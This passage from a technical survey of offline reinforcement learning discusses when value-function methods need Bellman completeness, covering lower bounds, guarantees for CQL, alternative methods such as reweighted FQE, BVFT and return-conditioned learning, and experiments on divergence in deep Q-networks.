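Zanette proves that if the class contains the true values, the error with probability 1 − δ is at most

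√(C · ln(|F|/δ) / n) / ((1 − γ)(1 − β)).

The approximation term is gone. Incompleteness instead multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − β), and therefore the number of samples by 1/(1 − β)². At β = 0.7 the error is about 3.3 times as large, or the learner needs 11 times as much data. This version is for finite classes, and the paper extends the analysis to richer ones. For the two-state chain with equal data, β depends on γ as follows:

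| γ | β | Factor on the error | Factor on the number of samples | What FQE does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 3.3 | converges |
| 0.8 | 0.992 | 130 | 17,000 | converges slowly |
| 5/6 | 1 | infinite | infinite | stays wherever it starts |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 16 | 260 | diverges |

At β = 1 the projected equation has more than one solution, so solving it doesn't identify the right one. The theorem applies to the minimizer of the corrected loss and to FQE's fixed point, but FQE may not reach a fixed point. In the last row, where γ = 0.95, it doesn't, even though the data are sufficient to find w = 0. Zanette notes that, in general, there may be no efficient way to find the minimizer.

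The assumption that the class contains the true values exactly also matters. In the sign-flip example, the class contained only a close approximation to them, and more data would not have reduced TD's large error.

### A small Bellman error when the data cover one policy

Guarantees for FQI need data that cover every policy it might consider, and real logs seldom provide this. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) give the example of driving data, which should contain few cars going off cliffs. They assume only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data represent the states and actions of one comparator policy π*, and aim to do nearly as well as π*.

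Their result is for linear classes with d features in problems of H steps. The inherent Bellman error ε is, up to a factor of two, the largest approximation error at any state-action pair, for functions with values between −1 and 1. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and on average falls short of π* by at most

(coverage of π*) × (a polynomial in d and H) × (√ε + 1/√n).

The coverage factor is small when the average features under π* lie in directions that the data represent well. For ε = 0, this result was the first guarantee for complete linear classes under single-policy coverage.

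When the data cover the whole state space, the loss is of order ε instead of √ε, and online learners also achieve order ε. As an illustration that ignores the other factors, ε = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.01 in those settings and 0.1 here. Reducing the loss here to 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001, and halving ε reduces it by only 29%. The proof also requires ε to be below a small constant times 1/(H²d³), or lower still if the weights can be large. With ten features and ten steps, this limit is below 0.00001.

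Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can improve on the square root in the worst case. For each algorithm, there is a problem with two features, two steps, four actions and good coverage of π* on which the loss is at least of order √ε + 1/√n.

The difficulty is that a tiny change in the features can reverse a greedy choice. In a simplified version with ε = 0.01, the first step leads to one of two states, but the learner doesn't know which:

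| State | Features of action 0 | Features of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.995) | (−1, 1.005) |
| Second | (1, 1.005) | (−1, 0.995) |

The reward is the second feature plus the first feature times an unknown weight, which is either 1 or −1. Choosing at random earns 1 on average. A learner that maximizes the second feature, the known part of the reward, takes action 1 in the first state and action 0 in the second. This gains 0.005 but makes its reward depend on the unknown weight. If the problem leads to the first state and the weight is 1, the learner earns only −1 + 1.005 = 0.005, compared with the average of 1 from choosing at random.

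Random choice solves this version, so the full construction adds states where the known parts differ by more. These states form 1/√ε levels, which is ten here. At the top level, choosing at random loses about 0.1, so a good policy would choose at random at the bottom and pick the better-looking action at the top. But neighboring levels have nearly the same features, so the learner faces the same uncertainty between them as in the simplified version, and it can lose reward whenever it behaves differently at two levels. To raise its probability of picking the better-looking action from 50% to 100% over ten levels, it must raise it by at least five percentage points between some pair of neighboring levels, which loses about as much reward as choosing at random at the top.

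The algorithm makes the same compromise by adding random noise to its weights before it picks the greedy action, so that its choices change gradually. Noise of size σ makes the policy's backups linear up to an error of order ε/σ, but reduces reward by an amount proportional to σ. Setting σ to about √ε balances these two effects.

In the lower bound, the comparator π* is not the optimal policy. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss could be of order ε when the data cover an optimal policy.

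### A complete class that still fails

For general function classes, learning can fail even when the inherent Bellman error is zero. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that learning can still fail when the class contains Q\* and is complete, and the data cover an optimal policy.

The example has three steps. At the start, the learner chooses between actions u and v. One leads to a random state in group A and then to a final state s_A, while the other leads through group B to s_B. The learner doesn't know which action leads to which group, and the states aren't labeled by group.

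| | Route through group A | Route through group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for the first action | 0.5 | 0.5 + Δ |
| Final action z | pays 0 | pays 1 |
| Final actions x and y | one pays 1, the other −2 | one pays 0, the other −2 |
| Best total | 1.5 | 1.5 + Δ |

The data contain both first actions and all the middle states, but only action z at the final states. The best policy goes through group B and then takes z, so the data cover it with a concentrability coefficient of 2.

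Since the data contain no information about x and y, the learner should plan to take z, and then needs to find out which first action leads to s_B. It could compare the average rewards of u and v, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Or it could wait until the same middle state appears both after a first action and before a final state, which takes on the order of √S samples when there are S states. With Δ = 0.01 and ten billion states, the two methods need roughly 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Until it has enough samples for one of these methods, the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess earns 0.5 instead of 1.51. The average loss is about 0.5, although Q* differs by only 0.01 between u and v.

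The mismatch arises because Q* gives the value of playing optimally afterwards. Playing optimally at s_A requires knowing whether x or y pays 1, which the learner can't find out. The class has four functions, one for each combination of the better first action and the action that pays 1 at s_A. Completeness doesn't help because both final states have an optimal value of 1. Every function in the class therefore gives every middle state the value 1, and no backup separates the two groups.

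In general, learning to within ε of optimal takes at least on the order of min(√S, 1/Δ²)/ε transitions. As Δ goes to zero and S grows, this exceeds any bound that depends only on accuracy, coverage, horizon and class size. A longer version of the example extends the result to whole trajectories, where the number needed can also be exponential in the number of steps.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for linear classes. A linear class that contains the four functions also contains their sums. The sum of the two possible functions for the last step is 0 at s_A and 2 at s_B, so its backup gives the two groups different values. A complete linear class would therefore need features that distinguish the groups, and those features would show which route the learner was on.

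Liu, Snyder and Wei place their result among the earlier ones as follows:

| The class contains | The data cover | The class is closed under | Enough to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | all policies | optimality backups | yes |
| The values of every policy considered | one policy | the backups of each of those policies | yes |
| Q*, with a linear class | one policy | optimality backups | yes |
| Q*, with a general class | one policy | optimality backups | no |

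### Gaps and regularization

The example depends on Δ being small. Suppose instead that in every state the best action is better than every other by at least Δ, a condition called a value gap. Small errors in the estimates then can't change which action looks best. If the learner knows Δ, the bounds of Liu, Snyder and Wei combine to give a loss of order

(H/Δ) · √(C · H³ · ln(|F||F′|/δ) / n),

where F′ is the class that contains the backups. Halving the gap quadruples the data needed. With continuous actions there is usually no gap, because some action is always almost as good as the best, but the paper proves a similar result if the value falls off quickly enough away from the best action.

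Their algorithm collects all functions that are consistent with the data, then looks for a policy that does well under each of them. Earlier methods picked the function with the lowest value at the start and followed its greedy policy. This was meant to be cautious, but it can lead to a risky choice. Suppose one plausible function gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second function has the lower maximum, so the earlier methods take the second action and lose 1 if the first function is correct. Taking the first action would lose only 0.02 if the second function is correct.

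A gap helps only if the learner competes with the optimal policy. In a variation of the example, u always gives an average reward of 0.6 and v gives 0.5. The values of both first actions are then known, with a gap of 0.1, but the learner still can't determine which one leads to s_B, so it can't match a covered policy that goes to s_B and takes z.

A gap does not make completeness unnecessary either. Liu, Snyder and Wei modify the example of Jia and colleagues by making one action worse by 10 in every state, so that the policy being evaluated becomes optimal. They also add an initial choice between entering the problem and taking a fixed reward. Finding a policy within 1/60 of optimal then takes a number of transitions exponential in H, even though the gap is constant and a class of two functions contains Q*. This extends the earlier lower bound from evaluating a policy to finding a good one.

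Regularization also restores learning. The learner maximizes reward minus α times the divergence of its policy from a reference policy. The optimal policy then picks each action with probability proportional to the action's probability under the reference policy times exp(Q(s,a)/α), so it changes smoothly as the estimates of Q change.

In the example, this removes the difficulty in one of two ways. If the reference policy sometimes takes x and y, the regularized optimal policy does too, so data that cover that policy must include those actions. If the reference policy never takes them, then in the regularized problem s_A is worth 0 and s_B is worth 1, so u and v differ by about 1 and the learner can easily tell which is better.

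When the loss includes the regularization penalty, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work by Uehara and colleagues (2023). For reward alone, the paper's bound still requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples.

### What this implies for Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is one of the most widely used offline methods. In the form that Liu, Snyder and Wei analyze, it chooses the f in F that minimizes

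average of [f(s) − f(s,a)] + λ · average of [f(s,a) − (fitted backup of f)(s,a)]²

over the data, where f(s) is the regularized value of the state under f. The first term penalizes functions that rate other actions above the logged ones, which keeps the estimated value at the start low. The second term keeps f close to its own backup.

CQL relies on exactly the combination of conditions in the lower bound. Without regularization, neither CQL nor any other algorithm can therefore have a general guarantee from those conditions alone. With regularization of strength α, and data whose states at each step follow from the transitions logged at the previous one, the paper proves a loss of order

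(H⁴/α²) · (λ · H² · ln(|F||F′|/δ) / n + H · C/λ).

This is the first guarantee for CQL with general function classes, as earlier analyses covered only tables. If λ is fixed, the second term does not shrink as data grows. The best λ grows in proportion to √n, so with 100 times as much data the Bellman term should have ten times as much weight relative to the conservative term. The loss then shrinks as 1/√n. But the factor H⁴/α² is a million for ten steps and α = 0.1, so the theorem is little help in estimating how much data CQL needs in practice. It also assumes completeness, and a larger network is not necessarily closer to complete.

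## Which methods avoid these failures, and what do they require instead?

Several methods work without completeness, but each requires something else, such as longer records, a second function class or a particular kind of dynamics. Among the alternatives from earlier sections, gradient-TD and target networks address instability but not a poor fixed point, PC-PG has to collect new data, and disagreement-based regression needs a class that is nearly right everywhere.

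### Regression on observed returns

Monte Carlo regression never uses its own estimates as targets, so its function class only has to contain the value function of the policy that produced the data. It needs a log of whole trajectories, or at least of the total reward that followed each state-action pair, rather than just separate transitions.

The fitted values describe the logging policy μ, but a learner can improve on μ by taking the action with the highest fitted value in every state. If the fit is within ε of Q^μ at every state-action pair, taking this action once and then following μ is worth at least V^μ(s) − 2ε. Over a whole discounted episode, the new policy is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than μ, and with exact values it is never worse. A small average error over the logs does not guarantee such a bound, as in Weaver and Baxter's two-state example.

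The logs support only one such improvement. Suppose the learner can stop for a reward of 6 or go on to a second state, where one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives 0. The logging policy picks each action half the time in both states and earns 5.5 on average. The logged returns after going on average 5, so the greedy policy stops and earns 6, although the best policy earns 10. A second improvement would need returns from the improved policy, which takes the better action in the second state, but the logged returns after going on still average 5. Q-learning finds the best policy immediately because its backup takes the maximum in the second state.

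### Bellman residuals and the second next state

Bellman-residual minimization doesn't need completeness either, because the gap between a function and its own backup is zero at Q^π. The difficulty is in measuring this gap. Write δ = f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π) for the error on one transition. For a fixed pair (s,a), the average of δ is the gap at that pair, but the average of its square is

E[δ²] = (f(s,a) − (T^π f)(s,a))² + Var(r + γf(s′,π)).

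The variance depends on f, so minimizing the average of δ² favors functions that give all possible next states similar values.

This biases even a full table. Let state A lead to u or v with equal probability and no reward, and let the episode then end with a reward of 2 in u or 0 in v. With γ = 1, the true values of A, u and v are 1, 2 and 0. If the data come from complete episodes, A appears twice as often as u or v. The best estimate for A is then the average of the other two, and the remaining loss is proportional to

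¼(u − v)² + ½(u − 2)² + ½v².

This is 1 at the true values but reaches its minimum of 0.5 at u = 1.5 and v = 0.5. A learner with these estimates would take a guaranteed reward of 1.7 instead of entering u, and lose 0.3.

Drawing a second next state independently from the same pair (s,a) removes the bias, because the product of the two errors, δ₁δ₂, averages exactly to the squared gap. In the example, the average product at A is (A − (u + v)/2)², which is zero at the true values. A simulator that the learner can reset provides such pairs of samples. A log contains them only when the same state and action occur twice, which is rare in a large problem. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* gives this "double sampling" difficulty as an intuitive reason why realizability alone has not been enough. Deterministic transitions also avoid the problem. The correction in the previous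 section, which subtracts the best squared fit in F, needs no second sample but is exact only for a complete class.

### Reweighting the regressions

FQE can diverge when state-action pairs occur at different frequencies in the data than they do in the long run under the policy π. *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) corrects this by weighting each squared error in the regression by a density ratio, the long-run frequency of (s,a) under π divided by its frequency in the data. The rest of FQE is unchanged, so any regression software that accepts weights can be used.

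On the modified two-state chain, FQE diverged with equal data from both states. Weights of 0.18 for state 1 and 1.82 for state 2 restore the on-policy weighting, under which FQE converged.

For any convex class, the reweighted method has a fixed point whose error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error of any function in the class, measured in the on-policy norm. The finite-sample theorem adds terms for the error left over from the starting guess, sampling error and errors in the weights. The last term shrinks as the class gets closer to complete. With a complete class, the weights matter only through their effect on coverage and noise.

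If every weight is within a fraction ε of the correct ratio, the backup multiplies value errors by at most γ√((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)). Convergence is guaranteed when this factor is below 1, which allows weight errors of up to about 10% at γ = 0.9 but only about 1% at γ = 0.99. Larger weight errors may still be harmless, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The learner usually has to estimate the ratio d from the same log. The correct ratio satisfies

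E[d(s,a) · (g(s,a) − g(s′,a′))] = 0 for every function g,

with a′ drawn from π, because in the long run the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. Standard estimators search a class of candidate ratios for one that passes this test against a second class of functions g. Van der Laan and Kallus regard stable, accurate estimation as the main practical obstacle and do not try to solve it.

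Long-run frequencies can also be the wrong weights. In the original two-state chain, the policy never returns to state 1, so they give that state no weight. The paper's appendix proves that discounted visit frequencies work too. If visits t steps ahead count β^t, the backup multiplies errors by at most γ/√β, which is below 1 when β exceeds γ². If the chain starts in state 1 and β = γ = 0.95, state 1 gets 5% of the weight and FQE's multiplier is 0.96.

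The experiments mostly use exact ratios, so they test the reweighting but not the estimation of the ratios. The first is a version of Baird's star at γ = 0.95. The logged policy takes the solid action with probability between 0.7 and 1, and the evaluated policy always takes it. As the overlap falls, ordinary FQE slows dramatically, while the reweighted version converges at nearly the same rate. But the evaluated policy stays in the lower state, so the weights discard every transition from an upper state. All rewards are zero here, but if the upper states had rewards, the reweighted regression would never use them.

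The second, more informative experiment uses random problems with 100 states, four actions and 10,000 logged transitions, and a five-feature function class that contains Q^π but is not complete. Ordinary FQE diverges exponentially once γ passes about 0.92, whereas the reweighted version remains stable up to 0.99, the largest value tested. At lower discount factors, the reweighted version can be slightly less accurate than ordinary FQE because large weights on rare state-action pairs add noise. Estimated ratios also prevent divergence, but the program estimates them in a full table, which is not feasible for large problems.

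### A second class of test functions

Minimax methods use two function classes. One contains candidate values, and the other contains functions that can expose errors in them. In the version by Zanette and Wainwright, in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a candidate f must satisfy

E[g(s,a) · (f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π))] = 0 for every test function g in a class G,

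where the average is over the data. The second factor is not squared, so its variance causes no bias and one next state per transition is enough.

A single well-chosen test function can be enough to find a policy's value. The error of a value estimate f at the start equals 1/(1 − γ) times its average Bellman error over the policy's discounted visits. If the test function g is the ratio of those visits to the data frequencies, then requiring the g-weighted average Bellman error on the data to be zero also makes this average zero, so f gives the correct value at the start.

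In the sign-flip example, TD estimated −1.04 for state 1, which is worth 1. A policy that starts there makes 10% of its discounted visits to state 1 and 90% to state 2. With these weights, the constraint at δ = 0.05 is

0.1(0.845 − 0.8w) + 0.9(0.2w − 0.205) = 0,

and its solution is w = 1. The estimate for the start is exactly right, even though the class cannot represent both values. The method needs only this weaker form of realizability, where some candidate satisfies the constraints and has the correct value at the start.

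The difficulty is choosing G without knowing the ratio. Zanette and Wainwright discuss several options:

- G can contain candidate density ratios. The guarantee then holds if the right one is among them.
- G can contain the possible Bellman errors of functions in F. A candidate that passes then has a Bellman error of zero over the data. Under completeness, the differences between functions in F already include these errors.
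- If nothing else is known, G can consist of differences between functions in F. For linear classes this gives the LSTD equation, so the nearly singular cases come back.

A learner can also combine the first two options and get a guarantee if either assumption holds. But every function added to G increases the allowance for sampling error, which loosens all the constraints.

With finite data, the method keeps every candidate that satisfies the constraints to within an error of order 1/√n. The lowest and highest start values among these candidates give a confidence interval for each policy, and the learner picks the policy with the highest lower limit. This policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, so the data need not cover all policies. For linear classes, the paper gives the first computationally tractable way to optimize a policy without requiring completeness.

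This does not contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In their example, the ratio for the policy that takes action 2 is positive only on the planted states. A class of ratios, like a complete class, must therefore contain a member for every possible planted set, and the error bound depends on the size of the class.

### A tournament between pairs of functions

BVFT, the algorithm from *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, needs no second function class. It relies on piecewise constant functions, which give one value to each group of state-action pairs. As with Van Roy's grouped states, fitted iteration always converges with such a class, and if the class contains Q*, Q* is the only fixed point.

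Most classes are not piecewise constant. One could round the values of every function in F and group the pairs on which all of them agree, but the number of groups can be exponential in the number of functions. BVFT builds a separate partition for every two functions f and f′:

1. It rounds the values of both functions to a fixed resolution.
2. It puts two state-action pairs in the same group if f gives both the same rounded value and f′ does too.
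3. It backs up f, averages the targets within each group, and scores f by the root mean square distance between f and the result.

The algorithm compares each f with every f′, records f's worst score, and returns the function whose worst score is lowest. If values range from 0 to 10 and the resolution is 0.1, each partition has at most 10,000 groups, even with billions of states.

Q* gets a low score in every comparison because each partition built using Q* groups only state-action pairs with nearly equal optimal values, so averaging their targets adds little error. A function far from Q* gets a high score when compared with Q*. Comparisons between two wrong functions may give meaningless scores, but those scores can't cancel the high score a wrong function gets against Q*.

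In the one-state problem with two actions, BVFT's partition keeps the errors from canceling as they can in Q-learning's update. Q* is (1, 2), but Q-learning with the class (θ, 2θ) can settle at about (−0.17, −0.35). The backup of that function is (−0.96, 0.04), so its first estimate is 0.78 above the backup and its second is 0.39 below. Q-learning's update weights these errors by the features, 1 and 2, so they cancel and the estimates stay where they are. BVFT's partition puts the two actions in separate groups, and the function scores 0.62, compared with zero for Q*.

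The stronger coverage condition has two parts. The data must contain every action with probability at least 1/C_A in every state, and no transition probability P(s′|s,a) may exceed C_S times the share of s′ in the data. The second part applies even to states that no policy can reach. BVFT needs this because errors spread according to the merged problem's transitions, which can connect states that no real policy connects. A weaker condition that covers only reachable states does not control these transitions, and the paper gives a simple problem where BVFT fails under it.

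The condition also excludes most large deterministic problems. If (s,a) always leads to s′, then s′ must make up at least 1/C_S of the data, so transitions can lead to at most C_S different states in total. Some noisy problems satisfy the condition with a moderate C_S. For example, each transition might first pick one of a few hidden factors, which then determines the distribution of the next state.

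To keep the loss within ε times the largest possible value, the number of samples needed grows as C²·ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), where C = C_A·C_S. At γ = 0.9, C = 4 and ε = 0.1, this is over 10^13, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the closest function in F has error ε_F, the loss bound increases by (4 + 8√C)ε_F/(1 − γ)², or 2,000ε_F for the same values. Comparing all pairs of functions is also infeasible for a large class, but practical for a short list of candidates.

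### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) doesn't learn a value function, so its function class only has to contain a suitable policy. It labels each logged state with the total reward that followed, then trains a policy to predict the logged action from the state and this label. To act, the learner supplies a high return as the label and subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. Decision Transformer is a well-known example that uses a sequence model.

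*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of deterministic problems to show the advantage. The problem with size parameter u has 3u + 3 states and two actions. A network with one hidden layer can represent Q* with two hidden units, and 16 are enough for an optimal return-conditioned policy. A Bellman-complete class must also contain the reward function, because that is the backup of the zero function. The rewards zigzag from state to state, so representing them takes at least (u − 2)/2 hidden units.

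In the simulations, with u from 16 to 160, RCSL reached the optimal return with 16 hidden units in every case. Q-learning never did, even with 4u units. In 47 of 50 settings its return was 1 below optimal, the same as that of a policy that always takes the first action, and in the other three it was 32.5 to 126 below. The optimal return is 4u + 2, so a gap of 1 is only 1.5% at u = 16 and less for larger u. Networks with 4u units are also wide enough to represent the rewards, so the experiment doesn't establish that incompleteness caused the gap, and the theorem doesn't imply that smaller Q-networks must fail. The data also favored RCSL, since three quarters of the logged trajectories were optimal.

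Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) needs dynamics that are close to deterministic, because when outcomes are random it can't separate good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 10 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Every logged episode with a return of 10 took the gamble, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and gets an average reward of 0.5.

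It also can't combine the good parts of different trajectories, an ability known as stitching. Zhou and colleagues prove this with a pair of problems, which in their shortest form have one state, two steps, and actions L and R:

| | Rewarded actions | Logged trajectories | Labels and actions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | R at step 1, L at step 2 | L, L and R, R | step 1: (1, L), (1, R); step 2: (1, L), (0, R) |
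| Problem 2 | L at both steps | L, R and R, L | step 1: (1, L), (1, R); step 2: (0, R), (1, L) |

Each rewarded action gives a reward of 1, so the best return is 2 in both problems. The labeled data are identical, but the right first action is R in one problem and L in the other. Whatever RCSL does when conditioned on a return of 2, it falls short of the best return by at least 0.5 on average in one of them. Tabular Q-learning solves both because it uses the individual rewards.

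MBRCSL addresses this by creating the missing trajectories. It learns a model of the dynamics and a copy of the logging policy, runs the copy in the model, and keeps only simulated trajectories whose return exceeds the best in the log. RCSL then trains on these. MBRCSL learns both the dynamics model and the policy copy by ordinary supervised learning, so it does not require Bellman completeness.

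They tested it on a maze whose log contained only detours to the goal and short paths that stopped halfway along the best route. The average logged return was 40.7 and the highest was 71.8. In three simulated robot tasks, the log contained the two halves of each task separately. The table gives averages over four runs, with returns for the maze and success rates for the robots:

| Method | Maze | Pick and place | Closed drawer | Blocked drawer |
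|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBRCSL | 91.5 | 48% | 51% | 68% |
| CQL | 34.8 | 22% | 11% | 34% |
| COMBO, which adds a learned model to CQL | 56.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Decision Transformer | 57.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitating the log (in the maze, its best 10%) | 54.0 | 7% | 38% | 61% |

The maze result shows stitching, since 91.5 is well above anything in the log. Another model-based method, MOPO, averaged 77.9 there, but with a standard deviation of 41.9. On the blocked drawer, plain imitation came within seven points of MBRCSL. MBRCSL also depended heavily on its models, and replacing either the dynamics model or the copied policy with a simpler network reduced its success on pick and place to zero.

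Simulation finds a better trajectory only if the logging policy would produce it by chance. If a good route requires 20 particular choices, each with probability 1/2, only about one simulated trajectory in a million contains them all. In a random environment, keeping the trajectories with the highest returns would also select lucky ones. Zhou and colleagues left stochastic environments as an open problem. More recent work by van der Laan and Kallus and by Mou keeps value functions but changes how the learner fits them.

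### Noise that makes value learning stable

Mou (2026) proves in *Continuous-time reinforcement learning* that some problems need neither completeness nor a second class of test functions. In these problems, the state moves continuously, and the action affects its drift but not its random noise. The learner observes the state and changes its action every η units of time. The essential condition is uniform ellipticity, meaning that the noise pushes the state in every direction with at least some minimum strength.

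A simplified calculation in one dimension shows why noise helps. Incremental TD is stable if the data average of f · (f − γPf) is positive for every nonzero f in a linear class, where P averages f over the next state. The w and 2w chain violates this condition for γ above 5/6. For a diffusion with noise variance λ and discount rate β, dividing the average by η and letting η go to zero gives at least

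β‖f‖² + (λ/2)‖f′‖² − c‖f‖‖f′‖,

where f′ is the slope of f and c bounds the effects of the drift and of uneven data. The middle term comes from the noise. It makes the whole expression positive whenever β > c²/(2λ), whatever functions the class contains.

The slope appears in this expression, so Mou measures errors in a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the size of its slope. The algorithm, Sobolev-prox fitted q-learning, alternates between two regressions. One estimates the advantage of each action over the logging policy's average action. The other updates the state values, with a penalty on changes in both the values and their slopes. Estimating the advantages separately matters because each action lasts only for time η, so its effect on Q is of order η and an error in the state values could easily hide it.

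The final error is at most a constant times the sum of the best approximation errors in the two classes, a sampling error like that of ordinary regression, and √η. The influence of the starting guess falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The approximation errors involve only the optimal values and advantages, so the classes need not contain other backups.

Both classes must also be convex and contain only very smooth functions. The learner must know the logging policy, which must cover the actions well. The discount rate must exceed a constant that depends on the dynamics, which limits the effective horizon. In the simplified calculation, c = 1 and λ = 0.5 require β > 1, so rewards more than about one time unit ahead are heavily discounted. Mou leaves a wider range of discount rates to future work. A vehicle whose noise affects only its speed would violate ellipticity, because no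 noise acts directly on its position. RCSL, by contrast, works best with almost no noise.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the class must contain | What the data or the problem must provide | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | The logging policy's values | Whole trajectories | Only one step of improvement |
| Bellman-residual minimization | The evaluated policy's values | Coverage, and two independent next states or deterministic transitions | Bias towards similar next-state values if there is only one sample |
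| Stationary-weighted FQE | A function close to the evaluated policy's values, in a convex class | Data wherever the policy goes in the long run, and an accurate density ratio | Instability from poor weights, and noise from large ones |
| Test functions | A function with the right start value, plus a suitable second class | Coverage of the policy to match | Wrong values if the second class lacks the necessary functions |
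| BVFT | Q* | Every action in every state, and enough data on every possible next state | Very large sample sizes, and too many pairs to compare |
| RCSL | A good return-conditioned policy | Nearly deterministic dynamics and trajectories that are already good | No stitching, and lucky outcomes that look like good decisions |
| MBRCSL | A good return-conditioned policy, plus accurate models of the dynamics and the logging policy | Nearly deterministic dynamics, and parts that the logging policy can join by chance | Model errors, and good routes too rare to simulate |
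| Sobolev-prox fitted q-learning | Smooth functions close to the optimal values and advantages | Noise in every direction, good coverage of actions and a short horizon | No guarantee for discrete states, missing noise or long horizons |

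## Do large neural networks escape these failures?

The argument for optimism about deep reinforcement learning is that many of the failures so far come from small function classes, while a large neural network can approximate almost any value function. If the network can also fit the Bellman backup of every function it represents, its inherent Bellman error is close to zero, and the guarantees for complete classes should roughly apply.

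Earlier examples limit the argument. TD diverges on Baird's star even though the class there contains every function, and no class, however large, can supply the value of an action that the data omit. Bad values from a deep network therefore have at least four possible causes:

- Misspecification: the network can't represent Q* or the backups that lead to it.
- Poor coverage: the data lack states or actions that matter.
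- Optimization trouble: the network could represent a good function, but training doesn't find it.
- Overestimation: the maximum in the target favors whichever action has an estimate that is too high.

### Larger networks reduce the error from bootstrapping

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, tested the optimistic argument on eight small problems, including grid worlds and a pendulum, where they could calculate Q* exactly. Their exact version of FQI computes the true backup at every state-action pair and fits a network to all of them, so there is no missing data or noise. They compared the distance from Q* to the function that FQI ends with and the distance from Q* to the best fit when the network learns Q* directly. The difference is the error that bootstrapping adds.

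With small networks, FQI ended far from the best function in its own class. With large networks, it ended much closer. A run counted as divergent if its largest estimate exceeded ten times the largest value of Q*, and only 0.9% of runs did. With sampled data, large networks overfitted, but they still earned more reward than small ones because the small networks' bias did more harm than the overfitting.

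An appendix to the paper goes further and argues that a linear class can't diverge if every state-action pair has some weight in the data. The two-state chain is a counterexample to this, since FQE diverges there with equal weights once γ exceeds 5/6. The argument needs a bound on the projection error that holds in every round, but in the chain this error grows with w.

On-policy data also mattered less than the theory of TD might suggest. With exact backups, the best policies came from weightings that spread over many state-action pairs rather than from weighting by the current policy's visits. But with sampled data, on-policy weighting beat uniform weighting. On a scale where an optimal policy scores 1, policies trained with on-policy weighting scored 0.45 with 16 units per layer and 0.39 with 64, compared with 0.19 and 0.25 for uniform weighting.

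### Unrealistic values in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained variants of deep Q-networks on 57 Atari games, using 336 combinations of settings and running each three times per game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They call it soft divergence when an estimate exceeds this limit.

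No run diverged without bound, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning diverged softly. Estimates often climbed above a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern on the two-state chain by adding a second weight u, which makes the estimates w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). This class can represent any two different values. TD's estimates first grow as if diverging, then converge to zero.

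To separate overestimation from the effect of a target network, the experimenters varied which network chooses the next action in the target and which one evaluates it:

| Who chooses the next action | Who evaluates it | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Network in training | Network in training (plain Q-learning) | 61% |
| Older copy | Network in training | 33% |
| Network in training | Older copy (double Q-learning) | about 10% |
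| Older copy | Older copy | among the lowest |

The method in the second row reduces overestimation but lacks the stability of evaluating with a separate copy of the network, so the drop in soft divergence from 61% to 33% suggests that overestimation causes a good part of it. Evaluating with an older copy reduces soft divergence further. Longer backups also helped. In plain Q-learning, soft divergence fell from 94% of runs with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets.

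Under plain Q-learning, soft divergence rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones, the opposite of what the experimenters expected. The larger networks still achieved the best scores. The rise in divergence does not contradict the results of Fu and colleagues, who measured the distance from Q* at the end of training on complete data. Under double Q-learning, the rate of soft divergence stayed near 10% at every size, which suggests that the cause is how the target is built rather than a lack of capacity.

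Agents that showed soft divergence usually played poorly, but some played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

Later work has qualified these results. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that target networks combined with ℓ₂ regularization make several divergent linear methods converge. However, they converge to a regularized solution, which can be useless, as in Manek and Kolter's examples. In newer experiments on long tasks, longer backups still help, but larger networks help much less than the 2019 results suggest.

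### Good features and growing errors

The lower bound with four features and ten steps showed that small errors can grow at every step even when the class contains the right values. To test whether this happens with features from trained networks, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, ran FQE (which they call FQI) on six standard control tasks, two simple ones (CartPole and MountainCar) and four with simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d).

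For each task, they trained a policy online and kept the last hidden layer of its value network as a fixed set of features. The network's own value estimates are a linear function of these features, so the linear class should contain a good approximation to the policy's values. They then evaluated the policy from a million of its own transitions, adding data from random behavior or a weaker policy without removing any of the original million.

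Adding data made the estimates worse. The table gives the root mean square error of the direct TD solution, LSTD:

| Data | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own million transitions | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| Plus 0.5 million random | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| Plus 1 million random | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| Plus 2 million random | 16.9 | 67.8 |
| Average true value, for scale | 321 | 337 |

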